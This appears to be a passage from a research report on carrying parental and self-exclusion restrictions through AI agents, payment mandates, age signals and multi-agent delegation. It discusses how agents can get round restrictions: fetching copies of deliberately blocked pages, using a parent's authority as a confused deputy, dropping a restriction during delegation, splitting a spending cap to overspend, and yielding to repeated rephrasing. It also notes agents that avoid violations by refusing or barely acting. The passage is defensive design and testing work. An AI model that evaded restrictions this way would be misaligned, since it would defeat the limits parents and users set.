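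In practice, errors tend to cluster. If the 40 pages came from ten sites, four from each, and the filter blocked or allowed whole sites, the chance of a wrong block would again be about 18%, but the agent would lose four pages each time. Error rates are also much higher than average for some subjects. In the 2002 test of school filters, the moderate setting blocked 5% of health sites. At that rate, an agent that needed 40 pages would run into at least one wrong block 87% of the time if the errors were independent. To keep that chance below 10%, the filter could wrongly block no more than about one page in 380.

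An agent that stopped at every block would therefore abandon many legitimate tasks, and one that always asked would contact Maya's parents during more than half of her 40-page tasks. Looking for another source is often better. If a filter blocks one page about Goya's war prints, a dozen museum websites probably have the same facts.

But an agent looking for another source can end up circumventing a restriction. *AgentHeal* (2026) tests what agents do when a barrier blocks the page a user asked for. Under its marking rules, an agent may use a copy of the same version. It may use a different version only if it could reach no copy and tells the user about the difference. Those rules are good for a dead link, but if Maya's parents deliberately blocked the page, the agent shouldn't fetch an identical copy.

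The agent therefore needs a reason when a page doesn't open. FORGE provides one, while Millstone and colleagues' system reports only that the request failed, so that the agent can't learn about the hidden rules. This secrecy makes sense for confidential company data, but in a family, an agent that mistakes a restriction for a broken link may look for another copy of the page. Maya already knows her parents' rules, so the check could reply "blocked: violence" without revealing the score that triggered it.

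With that information, the agent could choose its response to suit the task. When it is only reading, it could look for other pages on the permitted part of the subject, check each one the same way, and avoid copies of the blocked page. When it finishes, it should tell Maya what it left out and offer to send her parents one request covering all the blocks she thinks are wrong. Before spending money, it should stop and ask the parent. If Daniel's agent meets a blocked casino, it should stop without looking for another, since any other casino would break the same restriction.

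### Following the rules and finishing the task

An agent can follow every prohibition and still fail the task. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 555 customer-service and other business tasks, with a model playing the user. Of these tasks, 165 included something the agent must not do, such as changing another customer's record. Across the 2,640 trials of those 165 tasks, the systems passed the prohibition checks in 91.2% but passed every check in only 66.8%. On tasks without prohibitions, they passed every check 82.1% of the time.

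In 644 trials, the agent did nothing forbidden but still failed the task. The prohibitions didn't necessarily cause those failures, because the tasks that included them may have been harder in other ways. Banerjee and colleagues also point out that an agent may avoid a forbidden action because it refused, did little at all, or lacked the necessary tool. WebVoyager, one of the agents in ST-WebAgentBench, had only a small gap between ordinary completion and completion under policy, mainly because it rarely got far enough for the rules to matter.

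### A test of whether restrictions carry over

Researchers could test whether an agent keeps a user's restrictions by giving it the same tasks on two otherwise identical accounts, one with Maya's rules and one with no restrictions. The tasks would run on imitation shops and websites, so that no real shop would sell alcohol to a child's account. Some tasks would be forbidden on the restricted account, such as buying wine or collecting betting odds. Others would be permitted but easy to confuse with forbidden ones, such as buying grape juice or reading about the history of gambling laws.

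The test would produce two scores:

- Violation rate: of the forbidden tasks that the agent completes on the unrestricted account, the share in which it breaks a rule on the restricted account.
- Lost permitted tasks: of the permitted tasks that it completes on the unrestricted account, the share that it fails to complete on the restricted one.

Counting only tasks that the agent can complete without restrictions prevents an incompetent agent from looking obedient. Suppose that on an unrestricted account, the agent completes 90 tasks that the restrictions would forbid and 180 that they would permit. On the restricted account, it breaks a rule in 9 of the 90 forbidden tasks, a violation rate of 10%, and fails 27 of the 180 permitted tasks, a loss of 15%.

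Some of that loss would be due to chance, because agents don't perform identically each time. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 480 tasks in each of two rounds of CRM-Agent-Bench, but 30 results changed between rounds. In the second round, it failed 15 of the tasks it had passed in the first, or about 3%. Researchers could run the unrestricted account twice to measure this variation and subtract it from the loss.

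Existing benchmarks would need substantial changes to support such a test. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) finds that these benchmarks record too little about approvals, timing and earlier events to test many rules. In all 6,899 runs it examined from AgentDojo, a widely used security benchmark, the user sent one message and the agent then worked alone, so nobody could approve anything. A test of Maya's rules would need a simulated parent who approves some requests, refuses others and leaves some unanswered. It would also need a clock for the 21:00 curfew and a record of her spending across shops.

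The simulated child should also keep trying after a refusal. When Millstone and colleagues had a model keep rephrasing forbidden requests, agents with only written rules failed in 74.9% of runs, compared with 0.9% for agents with a fixed check. Some tasks should switch from a local browser to a remote one partway through, and the scoring should count a detailed summary of a forbidden page as a violation. The test would also need to be fairly large, because an agent that broke no rules in 150 forbidden tasks could still plausibly have a true violation rate as high as 2%.

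## How can a restriction reach the websites and shops an agent deals with?

An agent provider can only base its policy check on the facts it has. It may not know that a recipe box contains wine, and the shop that sells the box may not know that the buyer is 14. To apply a restriction, a website's operator may need to know that a visitor is an agent, that a person authorised the agent, and that this person is restricted.

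Engineers have made the most progress on the first two facts, but neither proves the third. An agent could identify itself correctly and present an order that Maya had signed, and the shop still wouldn't know her age. The evidence comes mainly from laws and technical specifications for agents and shops, which describe what software should do. There appears to be no trial with a restricted user.

### Is the visitor an agent?

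Websites often recognise automated visitors by the name in the request, which anyone can copy. Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that adds a signature. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current draft, which works like this:

1. The agent provider publishes a public key at a web address it controls and keeps the matching private key secret.
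2. When the agent requests a page, it adds three headers, which are lines of information sent with the request. One gives the address of the public key, one lists what the signature covers and when it expires, and one contains the signature.
3. The website fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the website decides whether to allow, limit or refuse the agent.

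A valid signature proves that someone with the provider's private key signed the request. Meunier and Major warn that it doesn't show whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. Their draft doesn't authenticate human users, so Maya's agent and her father's would look the same to a shop if both came from the same provider.

A minimal signature can cover only the site's name, so anyone who copied it could reuse it elsewhere on that site until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. The signature also doesn't cover the body of the request, which often contains the order, unless the agent adds a digital fingerprint of the body and signs that too.

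Agents can also sign extra headers, such as one stating what they intend to do. A provider could use one to send "user aged 13 to 15", but the draft doesn't define a header for this, so websites would have no agreed way to interpret it.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses similar signatures. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains how a shop can check that a request comes from an agent Visa has approved. According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, the agent also tells the shop whether it intends to browse or buy and whether the customer already has an account there, and it sometimes sends payment details.

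The account data could help enforce an age limit, because a shop that recognised Maya's account could look up her date of birth. It wouldn't help if she were using her father's account. Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce*, which describes the company's work with Visa and Mastercard on these schemes, asks whether customers have given their agents instructions that shops should respect. Maya's parents would want shops to respect their instructions too, although they aren't the customer.

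### Did a person authorise the purchase?

A *mandate* is a signed record of what a user has authorised an agent to buy, and within what limits. Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which uses two kinds of mandate. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the shop receives a checkout mandate showing what the agent may buy, and the companies handling the payment receive a payment mandate showing what it may spend.

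Either kind of mandate can be open or closed. A closed mandate authorises one exact order, which the user can approve on the spot. An open mandate sets limits in advance, such as "buy these shoes if the price drops below £80". The agent can later sign a closed mandate itself, and the shop and payment companies check that the order stays within the user's limits.

The user approves a mandate on what AP2 calls a trusted surface, a screen run by ordinary code rather than a language model, which should prevent the agent from inventing an approval. But the five roles in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* don't include a parent. If Maya approves the wine with her own fingerprint, the mandate correctly records that she wanted it. A provider could put the trusted surface on her mother's phone so that her mother approves the limits, but AP2 doesn't require this.

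AP2's *Payment Mandate* has fields for an amount range, a total budget, how often the agent may pay, which shops and cards it may use, and the payment dates. Maya's £30 weekly cap is hard to express with these fields. A "weekly" frequency would allow only one payment a week, because it requires a gap between payments. The budget covers every payment under the mandate and doesn't reset each Monday.

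Maya's parents would therefore need a new mandate every week, with payments on demand, a £30 budget and an expiry on Sunday night. Two £12 orders would go through and a third would fail. Anything she bought by hand or under another mandate still wouldn't count towards the budget.

The units could also cause mistakes. AP2 describes the amount range in the smallest unit of a currency, such as pence, but gives no unit for the budget. Its example budget of 1000.00 looks like whole dollars. A developer who entered 3000 to mean £30 might give Maya a budget of £3,000.

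A checkout mandate can limit the agent to named shops and a list of acceptable products. Everything in the basket must match the list, so a separate, unlisted bottle of wine would make the order fail. This is strong protection for a planned purchase, but somebody has to choose the products in advance. None of the mandate's listed fields can express "anything except alcohol" or "nothing with a minimum age of 18".

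AP2 lets developers define new kinds of limit by specifying a name, a data format and a method for evaluating each one. For example, a "no alcohol" limit could reject any basket containing a product marked as alcoholic. It would work only if shops marked those products and their software recognised the limit. If a shop's software didn't recognise it, the safest response would be to refuse the order.

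Mastercard has developed a similar system with Google. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) describes a chain of signed records:

| Who signs | What the record contains | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The credential provider, such as a bank | The user's email address and some card details | About a year |
| The user | Limits on what the agent may buy and spend | 24 hours to 30 days |
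| The agent | The final order and payment | About five minutes |

The periods in the last two rows are for an agent shopping alone. Software can enforce limits on amounts and merchants, but product names, brands, colours and sizes are only descriptive. If Maya's parents put "without wine" in a description, the payment system wouldn't enforce it. The system's limits listed in a draft published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) cover merchants, products, payees, amounts, budgets and repeat payments, but not age.

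*When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) announced that Mastercard would add these records to Agent Pay, its payment service for agents. Agent Pay replaces the card number with a token. *Inside agentic commerce* (Reiskind, McWaters and Vale, 2026) explains that tokens can tie an agent to an individual user. If the card and the agent account both belong to Maya's father, the token will identify him even when Maya is giving the instructions.

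These systems are still in development. AP2 is at version 0.2, Mastercard's specification is a draft numbered 0.1, and the Web Bot Auth draft expires in March 2027. Mandates also work only at shops that accept them.

Even a simple spending cap can be difficult to check before checkout. In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) used automated rules to assess 330 merchants with online stores. The rules could determine the full price, including all charges, at only 18. The full price may appear later in the purchase, so an agent should check Maya's cap again against the total in the shop's signed checkout.

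### Age signals from devices and app stores

An *age signal* is a message from a device, app store or credential that gives a user's age range without revealing her full identity. Apple introduced an interface for this, called Declared Age Range, in 2025. It works roughly as follows:

1. A parent sets up a child's Apple account with a date of birth.
2. An app asks the device about the age limits that matter to it, such as 13, 16 and 18.
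3. Depending on the family's settings, the device shares the age range, asks for permission first or refuses.
4. If the device shares it, the app receives a range such as 13 to 15, but not the date of birth.

California's AB 1043, signed in October 2025, makes a similar arrangement compulsory, as enacted, from 1 January 2027. Companies that make operating systems must ask for the user's age or date of birth when someone sets up a device account. They must give apps one of four age ranges: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. The law doesn't require a document check, so the accuracy of the age range depends on the honesty of whoever sets up the account. The law treats an app developer that receives the age range as knowing it.

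Utah, Texas and Louisiana passed laws in 2025 that make app stores mainly responsible for checking users' ages, although a federal judge blocked the Texas law that December. In some states, Anthropic's mobile app already uses the ages that app stores provide.

An age range isn't enough to apply every law. Mark Smith of the Centre for Information Policy Leadership gave examples from American states at a Federal Trade Commission workshop (FTC, 2026). Georgia's law, as written, sets a threshold of 16 for social media and 18 for pornography, and California's age ranges could serve both. But Louisiana's social media law defines a minor as someone under 16 who is neither married nor legally emancipated, and an age range doesn't show whether someone is married or emancipated.

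Age signals may be most useful to the agent provider. If Maya claimed to be 19 when she created her agent account, the provider could still learn from her phone's age signal that she was 13 to 15. It could then apply a teenager's limits wherever the agent's browser was running.

The signal wouldn't automatically reach the websites the agent visits. Apple's interface and AB 1043 send ages to apps, but a shop visited by a remote browser connects to the provider's server, which doesn't have the child's device account. Signals are also less reliable when a child uses a computer. Rescorla and colleagues note that desktop devices place fewer restrictions on what people install, including other operating systems, so they are less suited than phones to enforcing age rules.

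### Proving an age without revealing it

The usual age checks require the user to trust the company doing the checking, which learns who she is and which service she wants to use. Rescorla and colleagues point out that no technical barrier stops the company and the service from combining their records. They consider systems that check age on the user's own device much more private.

The European Commission's age-verification app is one attempt to help websites apply age restrictions. The Commission released the first version in July 2025 for national governments to adapt, and Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Spain were the first pilot countries. An adult proves her age once, for example with an electronic identity card, and the app stores a credential confirming that she is over 18. She can then show the credential to a website without giving her name or date of birth.

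If she showed the same credential everywhere, websites could use it to link her visits. To prevent this, the first version issued credentials in batches and used each only once. The Commission planned to later add *zero-knowledge proofs*, which show that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true.

A simpler method illustrates how someone can prove a minimum age without revealing their exact age. It uses a hash, a calculation that is easy to perform but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose an official issuer gives a 20-year-old a secret number, hashes it 20 times and signs the result. To prove he is at least 18, the 20-year-old hashes the secret number twice and sends the answer to a website. The website hashes that answer 18 more times and checks that the outcome matches the signed result.

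The website can't tell whether he hashed the number twice or 40 times, so it doesn't learn his age. A 14-year-old can't pass the test because her signed result is only 14 hashes from her secret number. She would need to reverse the hash four times to find a number that passed.

This method is not fully private, because the signed result would be the same at every website. A proper zero-knowledge proof hides the signed result too. The phone's proof reveals only that the phone holds a valid credential from an approved issuer and that the date of birth in it is at least 18 years ago.

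### When the credential belongs to somebody else

A proof of age shows that the credential's owner is an adult, but the person giving the agent instructions may be a child. If Maya's father has a credential on his phone and his agent can use it without asking him, she could borrow his agent to obtain a valid proof, and a website that checked it correctly would still accept it.

Rescorla and colleagues note that an adult could unlock a device for a child or lend the child a credit card. Checking the adult's face or fingerprint each time would make this harder, but they note that repeated biometric checks would also be less convenient and less private for users. For an agent, these checks should be reserved for the few actions that require an adult, such as buying alcohol.

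The phone should also show what the proof is for. "Confirm that you are over 18" is easy to approve without thinking, especially if the agent is working on another device. "Confirm your age to buy a recipe box with wine, £25" gives Maya's father a chance to notice an order he didn't place. The provider shouldn't save his proof for later orders, because that would recreate the problem with websites that remember an earlier age check.

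Parents' permission is harder to prove than age. Rescorla and colleagues write that a service can sometimes verify that an adult claims to be a child's parent, but not that the claim is true. An 18-year-old friend could pose as Maya's parent and approve her agent's purchases. It would help if her parents linked her account to theirs when they set up her phone, and if replacing the linked parent required that parent's approval.

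### A £25 recipe box with wine

Suppose Maya asks her agent to order a nice dinner for two, to be delivered on Friday. She is using her own account and card, and she hasn't spent anything else this week. The agent chooses a £25 recipe box that includes a bottle of red wine.

The table compares what each system could carry. A "barred category" here means a rule such as "no alcohol".

| System | Spending cap | Barred category | Age condition |
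|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | No | No | No standard field |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | None among the three types of information | None among the three types | None among the three types |
| AP2 | Yes | Only by listing allowed shops or products | No standard field, but developers could add one |
| Mastercard's Verifiable Intent | Yes | Only by listing allowed shops or products | None among the listed limits |
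| California's age signal | No | No | Yes, in four ranges |
| EU age-verification app | No | No | Yes, whether the user is over 18 |

The first chance to stop the order is when the agent reads the product page. If the shop mentions the wine only in the product description, a policy check that looks for products marked as alcohol would miss it. Brannon (2026), in *How to prepare for and safeguard AI-driven online alcohol sales*, advises shops to mark every restricted product in their product data. Brannon runs an e-commerce consultancy that could profit from this advice, but the advice is good. If the box were marked this way, the agent could reject it before ordering and look for one without wine.

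Suppose the mark is missing and the agent goes on to the mandate. The box costs less than £30, so it passes the spending limit. It also passes the product list if somebody has approved the box's identifier, because the box counts as one product in AP2 rather than as a steak, some potatoes and a bottle of wine. A separate bottle added to an approved box would fail the product list check. The order should stop at the mandate if the mandate includes a "no alcohol" limit and the shop's signed checkout lists the contents of the box.

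The shop then checks the order. Under UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of a standard for orders between agents and shops, the checkout mandate must include the shop's full checkout details and its signature. The mandate would be useful evidence if the family later disputed the order, but it doesn't show that Maya can legally buy wine.

Brannon argues that alcohol sellers need two records, one proving that the buyer can legally buy alcohol and one proving that the agent followed her instructions. He recommends building the age check into the order system, because an agent that skips the normal web page could miss a pop-up check. The shop should therefore ask for proof that the buyer is an adult before it accepts payment. Maya has no such proof, so the shop should stop the order and could offer her the same box without wine.

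AP2 lets a shop send an order back to the user for confirmation when it can't resolve a limit. This makes sense for checking whether Maya wants red or white wine, but her confirmation can't establish whether she is old enough to buy it.

Payment controls probably wouldn't stop Maya's order. The £25 payment is below her cap. Her bank could also block off-licences using the merchant category code, which card payments carry to describe the type of shop, but a recipe-box company would probably have a code for food. Visa also offers agent providers network-level controls and purchase instructions that the customer approves, but a control based only on the type of shop would have the same weakness.

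Delivery is the last chance to check age, so the courier should ask for proof at the door and take the wine back if only Maya is home. If her father answers and shows his identity card, the courier may give him the wine. He can then decide what to do with it, though the shop should have asked for proof of age before leaving that decision to him.

Some companies already keep some restricted products out of their own checkouts. Brannon reports that OpenAI prohibits alcohol sales through ChatGPT's shopping service and that Google excludes products requiring an identity check from direct checkout in its AI search. Those rules may not cover a browser agent that uses a shop's ordinary website.

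### Daniel and the gambling register

Daniel's self-exclusion needs a different kind of check, because he is an adult and an age signal wouldn't stop him. If he asks his agent to open an account at a British betting site, the betting company checks his details against Gamstop's register and refuses the account.

The agent doesn't need to tell the company that Daniel has excluded himself, as long as it enters his details accurately. A signed mandate for a £20 bet shouldn't override the company's refusal, because it proves only that he wants to bet today.

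Gamstop's check also reveals relatively little. A betting company learns about his exclusion when he tries to use an account there, and a bookshop or news site never learns about it. If his agent instead added "self-excluded gambler" to every request, hundreds of companies could record that label. Some might offer help, but an unlicensed casino could use it to find likely customers.

The register can't help when the agent looks for a casino outside the scheme. AP2's lists of allowed shops aren't much help either, because Daniel wants his agent free to pay anyone except gambling companies, and he would have to list every shop he might ever use.

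A card block is a better fit. Many British banks let customers block payments that carry the category code for gambling, and often make them wait a day or more to remove the block. The block can cover foreign casinos that use the correct code, but not casinos that disguise their payments or take another payment method. Daniel could turn on the bank's block and tell his agent provider about his exclusion. The provider could then stop the agent from opening casino sites, and the bank could stop a payment if the provider failed.

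If agent providers had direct access to Gamstop, Daniel wouldn't have to tell them about his exclusion. But more companies would then have access to a sensitive register, and they could discover the exclusions of people who had never asked them to enforce one. It seems better to let Daniel choose whether to share his exclusion with a provider.

### What an age signal gives away

An age signal that protects a child also reveals to the recipient that she is a child. Even without a name, an age range narrows down who she could be. Suppose Maya visits a website that has 10,000 visitors a day, of whom 400 are aged 13 to 15. The signal reduces the number of people she could be from 10,000 to 400. If one visitor in a hundred comes from her town, a website that knows both her age range and her town can narrow the group to about four people.

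Websites already change what they show visitors based on less information than an age signal. Chen and colleagues found that 5% of popular sites returned a different page to software that gave the name of ChatGPT's page fetcher than to an ordinary browser. An age signal could lead a shop to hide alcohol, as intended, but it could also help a less careful company aim adverts at children. The study tested agents' names, not their users' ages, so it doesn't show how common that would be.

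Agents could make the loss of privacy worse because they visit so many sites. If Maya's agent opened 40 pages from 20 companies to plan a dinner, sending her age with every request would reveal it to all 20, even though only the company selling the wine would need to know whether she is an adult.

A credential that proves someone is over 18 avoids labelling children directly. Maya would have no proof to offer, and an adult who declined to share his would look the same to the shop. But adults have to do more work, and those without suitable identity documents may lose access to things they are allowed to buy. A shop should ask for the proof only when someone orders a restricted product, so that most adults can buy ordinary groceries without it.

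### Sending the restriction or stopping the request

The most private way to enforce Maya's rules is to stop a forbidden request before it leaves the provider's system, so that a blocked casino site receives no sign that a child tried to visit. Blocking the request there also works for rules that a website has no reason to enforce, such as her parents' £30 cap or their ban on a particular gossip site.

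If the provider lacks facts that the shop has, the shop can often supply them without learning anything about Maya. For example, it can mark the recipe box as containing alcohol, and the agent can check that mark against her rules. Similarly, adult websites have been able to add a "Restricted to Adults" label to their pages since 2006, which filters can detect. However, a careless or dishonest site can leave the label out.

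The shop can't rely entirely on the provider either. Some agents will have no restrictions, and some providers will think Maya is an adult. A shop with a legal duty to check ages therefore needs its own check before it sells the wine. It should ask for proof that the buyer is over 18 and receive either that proof or nothing. It doesn't need her exact age, her parents' names or the rest of her family's rules.

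Parents' rules and most of Daniel's limits should therefore be enforced before the agent sends a request, with a card block or Gamstop's check as a second defence. For legal age limits, the provider should block what it can and the seller should check again at the point of sale. A website should receive a user's age range only when it needs it to choose safer settings for an account, as a social media service might. Maya's agent could then compare 20 recipe boxes without telling any of the companies that she is 14.

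## What happens to a restriction when an agent passes work to other agents?

When Maya's agent hands part of a task to a sub-agent, it has to pass on her restrictions too. The sub-agent may belong to another company and may pass work to further agents. *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) gives the example of a person who asks an agent to arrange a car rental. The agent engages another company's specialist agent, which contacts the rental service. The service is now dealing with software two steps removed from its customer. If the customer were 14, the service would have no easy way to find out.

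This section draws on technical specifications, draft standards and security papers about agents that take actions. None appears to include a test with a restricted user, so the conclusions about Maya and about Daniel, who has excluded himself from gambling, are inferences.

### Authority that can only shrink

*Attenuation* is the rule that authority may stay equal or shrink each time someone passes it on, but never grow. Asor (2026), in *Agent Delegation Chain*, states it as one requirement: the authority an agent uses must be a subset of what the agent before it granted. For a sub-agent working for Maya, this gives:

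Allowed = (what Maya may do ∩ what her agent passes on ∩ what the sub-agent's operator permits) − everything forbidden along the way

The symbol ∩ means the overlap between two sets. Suppose Maya may buy groceries, books and train tickets. She asks for dinner ingredients, so her agent gives a sub-agent permission to buy only groceries. The sub-agent's operator lets it buy groceries and medicines. The overlap is groceries, and her parents' ban on alcohol then rules out the supermarket's wine.

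A parent agent is more likely to allow shopping in general and forbid a few things, such as buying wine, than to list everything its child agent may do. The forbidden actions therefore have to be subtracted from the child's permissions. A complete list would make this unnecessary, because buying wine wouldn't be on it. Each agent may add to the prohibitions but may not remove any.

In the earlier example, the planner in Daniel's agent didn't tell a sub-agent about his self-exclusion. Hassan's draft requires the service that checks the delegation chain to reject the whole chain if an agent receives a condition and leaves it out when it delegates further.

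### The confused deputy

Attenuation doesn't help if the sub-agent already has wider authority from another source. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, which sold computer time. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory to record usage statistics, and the company's billing file was in the same directory.

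Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer gave the name of the billing file. The compiler had permission to write to that file, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, the company and the customer, and no way to keep them apart. A sub-agent can be in the same position. Suppose Maya's father has set up a shopping assistant on his account, with his saved card and a completed age check. Maya's agent asks the assistant to order a recipe box with wine. The shop would refuse an order from Maya, but it accepts this one because the assistant is using her father's authority, so she can order wine without tricking anyone.

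Tymshare first added a command that let the compiler choose which authority to use, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred using a *capability*, which both identifies a thing and grants permission to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but couldn't give it one for the billing file because he didn't have one. Similarly, Maya's agent could give the shopping assistant a token for one grocery order without alcohol, and the assistant would have to use that token instead of her father's sign-in.

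Niyikiza (2026) applies this idea to AI agents in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, and warns that someone can still steer an agent towards the wrong item if its token covers several. A token for "anything at this supermarket" would therefore solve little. Tokens also can't help if Maya starts the task from her father's agent account, because the chain then begins with his authority. Every sub-agent could follow the attenuation rules without receiving her restrictions.

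### Tokens whose limits are hard to remove

Most websites recognise a signed-in user by a cookie, which gives whoever holds it everything the account can do. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, designed a replacement to which any holder can add limits. It relies on HMAC, an irreversible hash calculated from a key and a message. A supermarket's macaroon for Maya might be built like this:

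```
s0 = HMAC(supermarket's secret key, token number)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "order at most £30")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "no alcohol")
```

The agent provider gets s0 from the supermarket, adds her parents' two limits and gives her agent the list of limits with s2. The agent can add another limit by using s2 as the next key. To remove "no alcohol", it would need s1, which it can't work out from s2. The supermarket knows the secret key, so it can recalculate the code from the listed limits. If someone has deleted a limit, the two codes won't match.

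A macaroon can also require fresh proof from another party. Birgisson and colleagues give the example of a private image that only members of a certain group may open. A family could use the same feature to require a parent's approval for large orders.

Only the service that issued a basic macaroon can check it, so a bookshop can't use the supermarket's macaroon. Whoever adds a limit still has the earlier version without it, and Hassan says newer designs have the same problem. The provider should therefore add the parents' limits before Maya's agent receives any token.

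OAuth, the standard that lets a calendar app read someone's airline bookings, takes a more centralised approach. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) specifies how an agent can swap one token for another. The agent sends a token representing the user, and sometimes one representing itself, to an authorisation server. The server then issues a new token, which can grant less access.

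The new token can let the agent impersonate Maya, so that a shop can't tell them apart, or it can name both Maya and the agent acting for her. If the agent delegates further, the token can also list the earlier agents. But under the specification, that history is "informational only", and services must not use it when deciding what to allow. A shop could learn that two agents had handled Maya's request without learning what either had been told to avoid.

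Each exchange requires contact with the server. Niyikiza and *CAPMAS* (2026), which proposes a system for large groups of agents, both treat this as a drawback and let agents narrow tokens without contacting it. This contact may help a family, because the server could look up the parents' current rules at every handover.

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) build on OAuth with three tokens. One identifies the user, one identifies the agent, and a delegation token signed by the user connects them. The delegation token can include limits, an expiry time and an address for checking whether the user has revoked it. South and colleagues consider ordinary language too imprecise to enforce limits on its own, so they suggest that a model translate the user's instructions into exact rules for the user to review.

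That arrangement suits an adult who wants to limit his own agent. For Maya, either her mother should sign the token and review the rules, or the provider should refuse any delegation that lacks her parents' limits.

### What the 2026 drafts carry

Engineers published many proposals for agent delegation in 2026, mostly as individual drafts that are not yet standards. These proposals focus on what an agent may do and on whose behalf. A restriction on the user can pass to other agents with the task only if somebody first turns it into a limit on the agent.

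*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to passing on a family's rules as written. Token exchange records who took part but not the limits applied at each handover, so the proposal adds a signed record that can include a policy for each handover. The authorisation server can also pause a delegation until the user approves it, though in Maya's case a parent would have to do this instead.

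Niyikiza's tokens list the tools an agent may use and the values it may enter. Hassan's tokens combine permissions with conditions that later agents can tighten but not remove. The conditions in his draft cover things such as account age and whether an agent may change data. None is specifically for a user's age or a barred category of goods, but developers could register new ones.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes a way for agents from different companies to exchange tasks without seeing each other's internal workings. Maya's agent therefore can't inspect a sub-agent's filter before giving that sub-agent work. A2A reached version 1.0 in March 2026 without built-in authorisation, according to AuthZed's *Agent-to-agent (A2A) communication*.

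| System | What it passes on | How Maya's alcohol ban could travel |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | The user, the agents and a list of permissions | As a permission the shop has defined, such as "groceries without alcohol" |
| Liu and colleagues | The agents and, optionally, a policy for each handover | As a rule in the policy |
| Niyikiza | Permitted tools and input values | As a limit on product type, if the shopping tool asks for one |
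| Hassan | Permissions and conditions | As a new condition that somebody would have to register |
| A2A | Tasks and messages | As ordinary text in the task |

A2A lets an agent pause a task to ask for authorisation. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains that the request travels back along the chain until it reaches someone who can decide. By design, the protocol doesn't specify what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. If Maya's mother approved one £35 order, a careless developer could treat her answer as permission for every later order.

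*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is a draft with more institutional support. Its authors include engineers from OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business, and an IETF working group has since adopted it. It explains how to apply existing standards to agents and doesn't propose a new protocol to fill these gaps. *DAAP* (Kumar, 2026) expressly leaves out policy languages, payments and records of budgets, which are most of what Maya's family would need.

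Niyikiza and Hassan both require a service to refuse any request with a type of limit it doesn't recognise. A new "no alcohol" limit would therefore block some harmless orders until shops supported it, but shops wouldn't ignore it.

Expressing a restriction as a limit on what the agent may do also protects the user's privacy. Daniel's agent can tell a sub-agent "no gambling sites" without explaining that he has excluded himself from gambling. Hassan still forbids personal data in the delegation chain, because companies that relay the request may be able to read it.

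### Three sub-agents and one £30 limit

Suppose Maya asks her agent to order food, rent a film and buy a present for a friend's birthday, and the agent gives each job to a different sub-agent. If it passes her £30 weekly spending cap on to all three, they can spend £90 in total without any of them exceeding £30. If each sub-agent then passed the full cap on to three more agents, and only those nine bought anything, the total could reach £270.

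Attenuation doesn't prevent this, because £30 is no more than £30. *AGENTCAP* (2026), a system that checks agents' tokens before they act, defines the rule formally. If *b* is the budget in the original token, *e* its expiry time and *d* the number of further handovers it permits, then a token derived from it must satisfy:

*b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e* and *d*′ < *d*

The budget here is a number of calls, but the same problem would arise with money. The formula compares each new token with its parent, not with the others. AGENTCAP also checks the remaining budget before each action, but this would prevent overspending only if all three sub-agents drew on the same total.

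The simplest solution is to give each of the three sub-agents a limit of £10, so that together they can't spend more than £30 and don't need to communicate. But if the food costs £16, the film £4 and the present £9, the food order fails even though the whole evening would cost only £29. The agent could divide the money unevenly if it knew the prices in advance, but it often won't.

A shared counter avoids that problem by reserving money before each purchase:

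1. A sub-agent finds an item and asks to reserve the full price, including delivery.
2. The counter adds the price to everything Maya has spent or reserved that week. If the total is £30 or less, it records the reservation in the same step. Otherwise it refuses.
3. The sub-agent receives permission to make one payment of up to that amount.
4. After the purchase, the counter records the actual price and releases any money left over. If the purchase fails, it releases the whole reservation.

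| Method | Food, £16 | Film, £4 | Present, £9 | Most the three could spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £30 limit for each | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | £90 |
| £10 limit for each | Refused | Allowed | Allowed | £30 |
| Shared counter | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | £30 |

Checking the remaining budget and recording a purchase have to happen in one step. If Maya had already spent £10 of a £30 limit and two sub-agents checked the counter at the same moment, both would find £20 left. Each could then spend £16, bringing the total to £42. *Provable Authority* (2026), a protocol for delegation by people, organisations and agents, avoids this by reserving the amount against both a per-transaction limit and an overall limit before it issues a single-use credential.

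The permission to pay should also expire before the reservation does. Otherwise, the counter could release £16 for another sub-agent to spend while the first could still pay.

A limit shared by several agents needs a single counter. Hassan's draft limits the number of changes a chain of agents may make, but each service keeps its own count. He acknowledges that agents using the same chain at several services at once could make the full number of changes at each. If three shops each kept a separate count against Maya's £30 limit, her agents could again spend £90 in total.

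Maya's agent provider could run the counter, but sub-agents from other companies would have to use it too. A weekly limit on her bank card would have much the same effect with less coordination, as long as every sub-agent paid with that card. Splitting the money among sub-agents is a reasonable fallback when one of them can't reach the counter.

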